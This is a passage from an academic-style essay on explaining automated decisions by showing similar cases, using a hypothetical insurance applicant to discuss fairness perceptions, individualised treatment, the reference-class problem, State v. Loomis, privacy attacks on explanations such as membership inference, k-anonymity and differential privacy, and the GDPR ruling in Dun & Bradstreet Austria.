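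Participants were right to rate those predictions as less fair than the others. The gap in ratings was wider with counterfactuals and similar cases than with factor weights, although for similar cases this difference was again only marginally significant (p = 0.07). A survey, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), describes counterfactuals and similar cases as better at exposing differences in fairness between cases. Factor weights and demographic percentages made people more confident that they understood the model, and so more inclined to see it as fair. A low fairness rating can therefore be a sign that an explanation has helped someone notice a problem.

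*Who Made That Decision and Why?*, published in 2025, reports a more favorable result for similar cases. In this online study of hiring recommendations, participants saw different explanations and believed that either a person or an AI system had made the recommendation. They considered the AI system less fair, but similar cases narrowed this gap and may have closed it, as did counterfactuals and certificates stating that experts had checked the system. Each participant saw only one version, as in the larger study by Binns and colleagues, where similar cases did little harm. Together, the experiments suggest that people don't reject such explanations outright, but tend to like them less when they can see an alternative or when the matching cases are poor evidence.

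### What it means to treat someone as an individual

The participant who defended Jing made a moral claim that philosophers have discussed at length. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a well-known example in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). A taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and she can't see which company it belongs to. Six of every ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab, so Red Cab is probably responsible. Most people still feel that a court shouldn't make the company pay on that evidence alone.

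Thomson argues that the number of taxis has no suitable causal connection with the accident. Red Cab would own 60% of the taxis whichever company's driver had caused the crash. By contrast, if a witness had seen a red taxi, the taxi would have caused the testimony. By this standard, Claire's accident is poor evidence about Sarah, because the insurer would have it on file however Sarah drove.

But Thomson was writing about responsibility for something that had already happened. An accident Sarah hasn't had yet can't have left any evidence. The insurer can at best look for things that might cause one, such as driving at night, and it knows how much these matter only from other drivers' records. Thomson's argument is therefore a reason to tell Sarah about her night driving instead of about Claire's accident, but it doesn't mean the insurer must ignore other people's records.

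Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in "We Are All Different" (2011) that treating someone as an individual is compatible with using statistics. One plausible version of the requirement is that a decision-maker should use all relevant information that is reasonably available. An insurer that monitors Sarah's mileage and speed would then treat her more as an individual than one that knows only her age. If comparing Jing with Joel were unfair, it would be because the comparison left out something important about Jing, which more data could correct.

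Benjamin Eidelson, in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), connects the idea to autonomy. He thinks we should give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped their life through their choices, and that we shouldn't make predictions in a way that belittles their ability to choose for themselves. This explains some reactions that the demand for more information doesn't. One participant in Binns and colleagues' study thought the applicant's own debts were a fair reason to refuse him, while another complained that people don't choose their gender or where they are born. Jing could work hard and do better than Joel, and a prediction based only on Joel leaves out that possibility.

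Under Eidelson's account, Sarah's premium is fair in some respects but not in others. She can control how often she speeds but not her age. She may also be choosing to drive at night, whereas a nurse on permanent night shifts may have no other way to get to work, and the insurer's records don't distinguish between these two situations.

Frederick Schauer is more sceptical of the demand. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argues that judgements that seem individual also depend on generalisations. A witness's report of a red taxi is useful only because people who say they saw something usually did. An applicant's unpaid debts are a reason to refuse a loan only because people who have failed to repay tend to fail again. The participant who accepted this reason was still relying on what other people had done, even though the remark concerned only the applicant.

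Schauer seems right that nobody can predict what a person will do without generalising. That doesn't make every accurate generalisation fair to use, and he accepts that there can be good reasons to avoid some, particularly those about race, which people have long relied on too heavily and whose use adds to a group's isolation. So if Sarah objects to the insurer comparing her with others, she needs to say what was wrong with this comparison, for example that it relied on something she can't change, or that the insurer ignored better information about her.

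Fairness also depends on what is at stake. An insurer can charge Sarah a high premium because her driving is likely to be expensive to insure, without accusing her of anything. It is much harder to justify giving someone a longer prison sentence because of what similar people did, since a prison sentence is a punishment.

### Which others?

Even if comparing people is acceptable in principle, someone has to decide whom to compare Sarah with. She belongs to many groups, and their rates differ. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and the demographic explanation that Binns and colleagues wrote for her is a good example of it.

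| Sarah's group | Share who qualified for the cheapest premium |
|---|---|
| Drivers with 17 years of experience | 35% |
| Drivers aged 30 to 39 | 31% |
| Female drivers | 29% |
| Drivers who regularly travel at night | 26% |
| Drivers who speed about once every two months | 21% |
| Drivers with one accident that was not their fault | 15% |

All six figures describe Sarah equally accurately. The insurer could quote the last one to make the refusal look inevitable, and Sarah could reply with the first. The figures also measure how often the insurer gave such people its best price, not how often they crashed, so they are better evidence of the insurer's policy than of the risk.

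We can't work out from the separate percentages what happened to people who belong to several of the groups at once, though they are the obvious people to look at. Suppose 1,000 drivers have 17 years of experience, 1,000 have had one accident that was not their fault, and 200 belong to both groups. If 350 drivers in the first group and 150 in the second qualified, anywhere from 0 to 150 of the 200 drivers in both groups could have qualified. The rate for drivers like Sarah on these two features could therefore be anything from 0% to 75%.

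The insurer could count the 200, then narrow the group further by age and night driving. The group would soon become too small to give a reliable rate, as groups of identical people often were in Dodge and colleagues' experiment. The narrowest group contains only Sarah, whose outcome the insurer is trying to predict.

Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson discussed the sentencing of Charles Shonubi in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001). Shonubi had swallowed balloons containing about 427 grams of heroin before flying to New York. The court found that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount of heroin he had carried on all eight trips, which nobody knew. The trial judge used an estimate based on 117 other Nigerian smugglers whom customs officers had caught at the same airport in the same period. But Shonubi was also a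 toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on other toll collectors would have been very different.

Toll collectors seem the wrong comparison, because the job has no obvious bearing on how much heroin someone carries. It is less clear whether nationality, airport or year matters. The data can show which groups have different rates, but someone must first choose which features to record and which differences to treat as relevant. An appeals court rejected the estimate because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi.

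Even a model such as logistic regression, which combines all of Sarah's features into one prediction, depends on which features the insurer collected and which drivers are in the training data. An explanation by similar cases also depends on how distance between drivers is measured, and a different measure might replace Claire with a driver who had no accident.

### A court considers a group-based score

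The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered in *State v. Loomis* (2016) whether a judge could use COMPAS scores in sentencing. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

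Loomis argued that the score violated his right to an individual sentence because it reflected how people similar to him had behaved. He also objected that the software considered his sex, and that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that a score can help a judge reach an individual decision as long as the judge also considers other information and doesn't let the score determine the sentence. The trial judge had said that he would have given the same sentence without the score.

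This is close to the idea that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information. But the court was uneasy about COMPAS scores and required future reports containing them to include written warnings. One warning is that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Another is that it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study confirming that it worked for people in Wisconsin.

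The second warning is more useful because a judge can learn from it what might be wrong with the comparison. The first applies to every statistical forecast, so it doesn't help the judge decide how much to rely on this one. A judge who reads it might ignore the score and trust a general impression of the defendant, but that impression would also rest on beliefs about how such people behave. Schauer would say that the judge had only swapped one generalisation for another, and the new one would have no known error rate.

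An explanation like those in Dodge and colleagues' experiment would make the first warning more concrete. A judge who read that 12 of 22 matching defendants had reoffended would know that the group was small and that ten of its members had not reoffended. The judge still wouldn't know whether these defendants were the right people to compare with Loomis, but could ask how the program had chosen them.

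### Does the example create the unfairness?

Suppose the insurer replaces the paragraph about Claire with a list of factor weights for Sarah. The list shows that night driving raised her predicted risk, but the model learned that link from the accidents of other night drivers, perhaps including Claire. The counterfactual about driving less at night depends on the same records. Sarah's premium is the same whichever explanation she receives. If it is unfair to base it on what happened to other drivers, it is unfair under every explanation, and the list of weights only makes the unfairness harder to notice.

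Some comments fit this view. The remark about "reducing a human being to a percentage", which gave Binns and colleagues' paper its title, came from a participant reacting to a figure of 20%, not to a single comparable person. Another participant objected to the assumption that gender determines how someone acts. In Dodge and colleagues' experiment, a few people questioned whether the training data were accurate or biased, and almost all of them had seen either similar cases or demographic percentages. Explanations that mention other people seem to make participants ask who those people were.

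But Claire's case may also lead Sarah to believe that she is unfairly paying more because one stranger had a bad year. That belief is wrong unless the model predicts from a few individual records or Claire's record had an unusually large influence on it.

The paragraph about Claire shows that the insurer judged Sarah by what happened to other people, which is true of all decisions made with such models. It may also imply that the insurer judged her by Claire in particular, which is rarely the case. People who object to judging Sarah by what happened to others are objecting to the decision, but those who object to judging her by Claire may be objecting only to the explanation. A low fairness rating could reflect either objection, and neither experiment was designed to distinguish them.

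An organisation shouldn't choose an explanation because people rate it as fairest, since it could improve its ratings by replacing similar cases with factor weights in its explanations, without changing a single decision. Binns and colleagues say that an explanation that makes a decision seem fairer by exploiting people's biases might face the same criticism as "nudging", the practice of steering people's choices without their noticing.

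### Separating the possible causes

People may also have rated similar cases lower for reasons that have little to do with resemblance, such as weak evidence. A participant in the first study said she didn't know how many previous customers the decision was based on, and the complaint about the 22 defendants was about both their number and their mixed outcomes. If weak evidence is the main problem, people should accept a comparison with a large group whose members nearly all had the same outcome.

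Another possible reason is the lack of useful advice. Some of Binns and colleagues' participants accepted a refusal more readily when the explanation told the applicant what to change, such as borrowing less. That may explain why similar cases scored consistently lower than counterfactuals in that study. But missing advice can't explain the result of Dodge and colleagues' experiment, where similar cases differed marginally from factor weights and demographic percentages, neither of which gives advice. The counterfactuals there weren't of much practical use either, because they often concerned things a defendant couldn't change, such as age, earlier convictions or race.

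The single-person format could also lower ratings, since people can easily dismiss Joel and Claire as exceptions. But Dodge and colleagues usually reported on a whole group of identical people and still found slightly lower ratings. This suggests that the format isn't the full explanation, although their groups were often small and divided.

An experiment could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. All participants would read about the same refusal and learn what share of similar drivers had accidents, which would be 55% for half of them and 90% for the other half. Half of each group would also read a description of Claire, and half of each resulting group would learn what Sarah could change to get the lower premium. The eight versions should be about equally long.

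If weak evidence is the problem, ratings should rise when the share goes from 55% to 90%. If people want advice, adding it should raise ratings whether or not Claire appears. If they dislike the single-person format, ratings should be higher without her. If ratings stay low even with a 90% share, useful advice and no Claire, people probably object to the comparison itself.

*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) used a similar approach for loan refusals. Some participants saw counterfactuals alone, and others saw them with a list of the factors and their importance, so the researchers could tell whether the counterfactuals worked without the list. The researchers also asked separately about the fairness of the procedure and of the information people received. That distinction would be useful here, because Sarah might find the insurer's method acceptable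 but its explanation poor. None of the study's four explanations used similar cases.

Two further groups could test whether reading about Claire, a similar driver, makes the decision seem unfair or reveals why it already was. Both groups would see the factor weights without an example, but one would also read that the model had learned those weights from the accidents of thousands of other drivers. If the added sentence lowered ratings of the decision as much as reading about similar drivers does, the weights alone had probably left out something that people care about. If the sentence made no difference and Claire still lowered the ratings, the problem would more likely be the example itself.

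The experiment would also need people to judge one version on its own and, in a separate round, to compare several, since Binns and colleagues found clear differences mainly when people compared versions. Ideally the decisions would affect the participants themselves, for instance by changing how much they earn from the study, and some would be favourable. Every decision in Binns and colleagues' stories went against the person, so we can't tell from them whether Sarah would mind being compared with Claire if the comparison had earned her the cheapest premium.

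## What do example explanations reveal about the people in the data?

When the insurer explained Sarah's premium, it also told her about Claire's driving, including her occasional speeding and an accident. Nothing in the story suggests that Claire agreed to this. Dodge raises the same problem with a robot that botches a delivery to a woman named Alice. A developer may need to check earlier deliveries to find the fault, but it is doubtful whether Alice should be able to see what other people received.

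### A record without a name

Leaving out Claire's name would do little to hide her. Dodge warns that an anonymised case may still allow "indirect identification" through details such as a combination of gender, race, birth date and location.

Suppose the insurer has 100,000 customers and half are women. If one woman in 50 is aged 38, 1,000 remain. If one in five of those has 18 years of experience, 200 remain. If one in 20 of those drives about 850 miles a month, 10 remain, and if one in ten of those makes a quarter of her trips at night, only one customer fits the description. A colleague who knows Claire's age, commute, late shifts and insurer could recognise her, and would then learn about the speeding and the accident.

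The match is less certain if the colleague doesn't know who insures Claire. In a country with 30 million drivers, about 300 people would fit the same description. But people who know someone well often know such details, and every feature the insurer adds to make the comparison with Sarah more convincing also makes Claire easier to recognise.

### Testing whether someone was in the training data

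In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out only whether a given person's record was in the training data. Even this can harm the person. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular disease, anyone in the training data had that disease.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested how easily explanations that show influential training examples reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. An attacker who already has the record submits it as a new case and asks for an explanation. A training record often has a strong influence on the model's prediction for that same record, so it may come back as one of the examples. If it does, the attacker knows that the person was in the data, unless somebody else has an identical record. If it doesn't, the attacker can't tell whether the person was in the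 data.

Shokri and colleagues trained logistic regression models on three small datasets. Two had 2,000 records each, one from hospital patients and the other from a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The third had 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, which a neural network had converted into 2,048 numbers each. The researchers ran each experiment ten times. The last three columns of the table give the share of training records that were returned as explanations of themselves, with each column showing the result for a different number of examples seen by the attacker.

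| Records | Share of the data | One example | Five examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: everyone | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Hospital: under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital: aged 10 to 20 | 0.7% | 23% | 62% | 95% |
| Hospital: white | 75% | 32% | 62% | 74% |
| Hospital: African American | 19% | 36% | 66% | 78% |
| Hospital: Hispanic | 2% | 40% | 61% | 77% |
| Hospital: Asian American | 0.6% | 33% | 70% | 95% |
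| Income: everyone | 100% | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Income: under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Income: Black | 10% | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| Income: Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 21% | 40% | 48% |
| Photographs: all | 100% | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Photographs: birds | 0.6% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

With five examples, the attack exposed nearly two-thirds of the hospital patients and all the children under ten. Each run included only about four of these children, for a total of 40 over ten runs, and some children may have been counted more than once. The 100% figure is therefore a reason for concern about young children in this dataset, but it doesn't estimate their risk precisely.

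Some minorities were less exposed than average. With five examples, Hispanic patients were slightly less likely than the average patient to come back as their own explanation. In the income data, Black people were less exposed than average, and people under 20 were almost completely safe. Shokri and colleagues point out that only three of the 2,510 people under 20 in the full dataset earned more than $50,000, and none of the three was in any training set. A model can easily predict the others' incomes from their age, so no single record matters much. Similarly, 12% of the Black people in the data had high incomes, compared with 25% of everyone. A group's exposure seems to depend less on its size than on how hard its members' outcomes are to predict.

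Showing a training example as an explanation discloses the record itself. Other kinds of explanation can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues showed this for some lists of feature weights, but an attacker has to infer membership from statistical signs in the weights and will sometimes be wrong.

### Why unusual records appear most often

The loan that lost 12 thousand had the most influence on the predictions of the lender that averaged four past loans to predict every loss. If this lender showed every applicant only the most influential loan, it would always show that one, and the other three borrowers would never appear.

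More records can be influential in a model with many features, but they are still exposed very unevenly. In the dog and fish data, one photograph typically appeared among the five examples for 1,069 of the 1,800 training images, while 1,364 photographs never appeared. Pictures of a bear, a bird and a beaver eating fish, all labeled "fish", appeared consistently. In the hospital data, 63% of the records appeared in their own explanations and another 36% did not appear in any training record's explanation, so hardly any appeared only in the explanations of others.

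Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) describe the same pattern in *SoK*, a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy affect one another. Outliers and members of minority groups who are hard for a model to generalise from face a higher privacy risk, partly because their records are more likely to be used as explanations.

Searches for similar cases can single people out too. A new driver with ordinary habits might match any of several hundred customers, so the insurer would rarely show the same one twice. But if only one past customer worked permanent night shifts, every new customer who works nights is likely to see that person's record. Criticisms expose such people even more, because methods like MMD-critic are designed to pick out exceptions, and the insurer would show the same few to everyone.

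### Recovering the dataset by asking repeatedly

An attacker may also try to collect as much of the training data as possible. Random queries soon stop producing new records, because the same few influential ones keep coming back. Shokri and colleagues therefore searched for inputs on which the records already found have no influence, so that the explanation has to show a different one. For each record found, their attack sends many slightly different queries that all return it. The attack then uses the influence scores returned with the examples to calculate how the record's influence varies with the input, and so where it drops to zero.

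| Data | Features | Training records | Records recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish photographs | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1,790 | 99.4% |
| Income | 104 | 2,000 | 91.5 | 4.6% |
| Hospital | 127 | 2,000 | 81.1 | 4.0% |

The results differ so much mainly because the datasets have different numbers of features. Each time the attack finds a record, it has to rule out one more direction to search for new inputs, so it can't recover more records than there are features. The photograph data had more features than photographs, while the two tables had far fewer features than records.

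Recovering almost a whole dataset would be hard to do unnoticed, because the attack uses about one query per feature for each record, or roughly 3.7 million queries for the photographs. It also needs the influence scores, which an organisation could leave out. The hospital result may be more worrying, even though recovery was only 4%, because about 10,000 queries would be enough to obtain the records of 81 patients.

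A simpler attack, which doesn't need the scores, submits each record it finds as the next query until no new records come back. From a random start, it usually recovers slightly more than the largest group of records that lead to one another. That group contained an average of 228 hospital records (about 11% of the dataset), 167 income records (8%) and 50 photographs (3%). On the hospital and income data, this attack therefore did better than the one that uses the scores.

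### From 2,000 records to a million

An insurer's training set would be much larger than these. Shokri and colleagues found that as the training set grew, the share of records that came back as their own explanations fell, but so slowly that the number of people exposed still increased. They tested only training sets small enough that they could retrain the model once for each record, leaving that record out. The trend might not continue to a million customers, and other kinds of model might behave differently.

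For a large neural network, the insurer would have to rely on influence estimates, which Basu and colleagues found can be badly wrong. The insurer might then fail to return a person's own record even if it was in the training data, which would make membership inference less reliable. But the people whose records the insurer did show would still be exposed, for an explanation that might be wrong.

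Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 57 studies of privacy in explanations published between 2019 and 2024. They think the privacy problem is far from solved because researchers keep finding new attacks.

### Counterfactuals that describe another person

Sarah's counterfactual doesn't describe anyone else, but some programs instead use a real training record that received the better outcome. This avoids a problem with altered records, which can describe someone who couldn't exist, such as the ten-year-old with a PhD in an example from Karolczak and Stefanowski.

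Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe an "explanation linkage attack" that could exploit this. Suppose the insurer tells a man that he would have got the cheapest premium if he had been like a past customer who is 52, drives 300 miles a month and has a heart condition. He knows that his neighbour is 52, rarely drives and uses the same insurer. By linking the record to her, he learns about her heart condition. He could also seek out her record by applying with details close to hers.

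Even counterfactuals that don't copy a real record can leak information. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) treats a set of counterfactuals like synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and applies membership inference attacks designed for such data. The attacks succeeded using only the counterfactuals, whereas earlier ones usually had to query the model. Sarah couldn't do much with the single counterfactual she receives, but a broker who handles thousands of applications could collect a large set.

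### Limiting who sees the cases

The simplest protection is to show real cases only to people who are already entitled to see them. A hospital doctor who is already allowed to view past patients' scans learns less new information from being shown a similar one than a member of the public would. An underwriter could look at Claire's record while deciding Sarah's premium, without showing it to Sarah.

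This keeps the explanation intact for the professional, but it offers no guarantee against a dishonest or careless employee. It also leaves Sarah with no example, so she would have to rely on the underwriter to notice that Claire was a poor comparison.

Limiting the number of queries would make it harder to recover a whole dataset, but membership inference takes only one query per person. The insurer could refuse to show any record identical to the query, but an attacker could then change one value slightly and would probably still get the same record.

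The insurer could instead ask customers for permission and show only the records of those who agree. Claire would then have a choice, although she might not realise how easily her friends could recognise her. Sarah would see the most similar volunteer, who might be much less like her than the most similar customer. If the record with the most influence on Sarah's result belonged to someone who had refused, the insurer couldn't show it.

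### Making the record less precise

The insurer could also describe Claire in ranges, as a woman aged 35 to 44 who drives 800 to 1,000 miles a month and makes 20% to 30% of her trips at night. Under k-anonymity, at least k people in the data must share each description. If k is 5, the colleague can narrow the search to a group of at least five customers but can't tell from the description which one is Claire.

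This protection has gaps. If all five customers had accidents, the colleague would learn that Claire had one without knowing which record was hers. Two explanations can also reveal more together than either does alone. If one gives Claire's age as 35 to 38 and another as 38 to 44, anyone who knows that both are about her can work out that she is 38. Ferry and colleagues note that k-anonymity gives no formal guarantee of privacy and doesn't suit machine learning well.

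An extension called t-closeness addresses the case where all five had accidents. It requires the distribution of values in each group to be close to the distribution in the whole dataset. If 10% of all customers had accidents, roughly 10% of each group must have had them. The colleague would then learn almost nothing about Claire's accident. Sarah would also learn almost nothing about the risk of driving like Claire, because similar cases are useful as evidence only if similar people have different outcomes from everyone else, and t-closeness hides that difference.

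Ranges also make it harder to compare two people. Sarah drives 800 miles a month, and if Claire's record shows only 800 to 1,000, Sarah can't tell how much further Claire drove. But the insurer could report how many of the five had accidents, which would be better evidence than Claire's outcome alone.

Goethals and colleagues suggest applying k-anonymity only to the explanations rather than to all the data, and found that this gave better explanations. Unusual people remain a problem either way. To group a nurse who does 90% of her driving at night with four other people, the insurer might have to describe her as someone who does between 30% and 90% of it at night, which tells other night workers very little. It could leave her out, but then those workers would get an even less relevant comparison. Shokri and colleagues describe this as a choice between exposing members of minorities and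 giving them poor explanations.

### Inventing a case

A program can generate an artificial person instead of showing a real one. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Adversarial Network for Case-Based Explainability in Medical Image Analysis* (Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso, 2021) proposes using a neural network to change a retrieved medical image so that it no longer reveals the patient's identity but still shows the signs of disease that made it useful as an explanation.

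Using artificial records does not by itself guarantee privacy. A generator may reproduce parts of its training data, and attacks on synthetic data can reveal who was in the original data. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore propose, as future work, creating synthetic prototypes that have a mathematical privacy guarantee and still follow the distribution of the real data.

Even if an invented driver reveals nothing about any real person, she can't serve the same purpose in the explanation as Claire. Her accident isn't evidence, because it never happened. The program invented it because it had learned that such drivers often have accidents, so it is only a statistical prediction presented as a story. She also can't be a precedent, because the insurer never decided her premium, or a training record that influenced the model, because she wasn't in the training data.

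An altered medical image is a partial exception, because the original patient's confirmed diagnosis gives it some connection to a real outcome. But the doctor has to trust that the network kept the right details. If it removed a faint but important shadow, the image would no longer match the diagnosis, and the doctor would have no way to check.

Invented cases are better suited to showing what a class looks like, as the best generated heartbeat signals did in the study by Obermair and colleagues. An insurer could reasonably show Sarah an invented typical safe driver if it said plainly that the driver was not real, but it would be lying if it called that driver "a previous customer".

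### Bounding what anyone can learn about one person

Differential privacy is the only one of these protections that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires a computation to include enough randomness that its output would be almost as likely without any one person's record. Let D be the data with Claire's record and D′ the same data without it. For any set S of possible outputs of the computation M,

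P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ allows for a small probability that the protection fails.

If δ is 0 and ε is 1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 2.72. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that Claire is in the data can then become at most 73% sure. With an ε of 5 the limit is 99.3%, so the term "differential privacy" means little unless the organisation also gives ε. The guarantee also weakens as more explanations are released, since ten explanations with an ε of 0.1 each can add up to an ε of 1.

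An insurer can't show Claire's real record under a meaningful differential privacy guarantee. Suppose it would show Sarah that exact record half of the time if Claire is in the data, and never if she isn't. The definition then requires 0.5 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ must be at least 0.5, which allows the protection to fail half of the time. Influential examples conflict with the guarantee even more directly, because it limits how much removing any one record can change the output.

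The insurer could still train its model with differential privacy. A common method limits the size of each record's gradient during training and adds random noise. The privacy guarantee covers everything the insurer calculates from the finished model alone, including any number of predictions. But it doesn't cover an explanation that includes a customer's record retrieved from the training data.

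Counts are more compatible with differential privacy. Take the group of 22 identical defendants from Dodge and colleagues' experiment, and suppose again that 12 of them reoffended. The group's size is public. To release the count with an ε of 1, a program can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, which changes the count by no more than 3 about 95% of the time. The published share could then be anywhere from 41% to 68%. With an ε of 0.1, the noise could change the count by 30, which is more than the size of the group. In a group of 2,200 people, a change of 30 would shift the share by only 1.4 percentage points.

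Differential privacy therefore works best for large groups of similar people, whose rates also provide the best evidence. It can't give a detailed picture of someone unusual, because the noise has to hide any pattern that depends on one person. A program could use it to generate artificial drivers, but the only nurse on permanent night shifts would probably leave no clear trace in them. This would protect her from exposure, but the next nurse to apply wouldn't learn that anyone like her had driven for years without an accident.

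### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to both Sarah and Claire. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when a decision involves no human judgement and affects them significantly. Under Article 15(4), the right to a copy of one's own data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The GDPR still covers Claire's record after her name is removed if someone could identify her from it.

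The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with both provisions. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency claimed that its method was a trade secret. The information it gave her included a score suggesting very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

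A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's own data, the formula, and the value the agency had assigned her for each factor. To let her check that these were accurate, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. The court asked whether an authority or court could examine other people's data on CK's behalf, and whether she should receive such data with the identities disguised.

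A list of scores alone would be fairly harmless, but it wouldn't help CK much. She could see how her score ranked, but not whether the agency had treated people like her in the same way. To check that, she would need to know the data behind each score. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of this data, and together these would identify many people almost as surely as their names.

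The Court of Justice decided that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. It did not rule on whether the agency had to hand over the list.

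If an organisation believes that an explanation would contain trade secrets or protected data about other people, it must give that information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Concern for other people's rights should not lead to a refusal of all information. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

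Before the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion, thought that the right to an explanation should not, in principle, extend to other people's personal data. He also thought that anonymised examples of similar processing could help someone understand a decision. His opinion was advisory, and the judgment doesn't take up this suggestion. The judgment mentions guidelines that call for "real, tangible examples", but in connection with a decision's significance and consequences, not as a reason to show people one another's records.

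If Sarah's premium falls under these rules, the insurer could probably comply by telling her how much less she would have to drive at night. The insurer would then struggle to argue that it had to tell her about Claire. But a counterfactual like this can't show Sarah whether the insurer gave its cheapest premium to someone with a record like hers. To find that out, someone has to look at other customers' records, and under the ruling a court or data protection authority could do so before deciding what Sarah may see.
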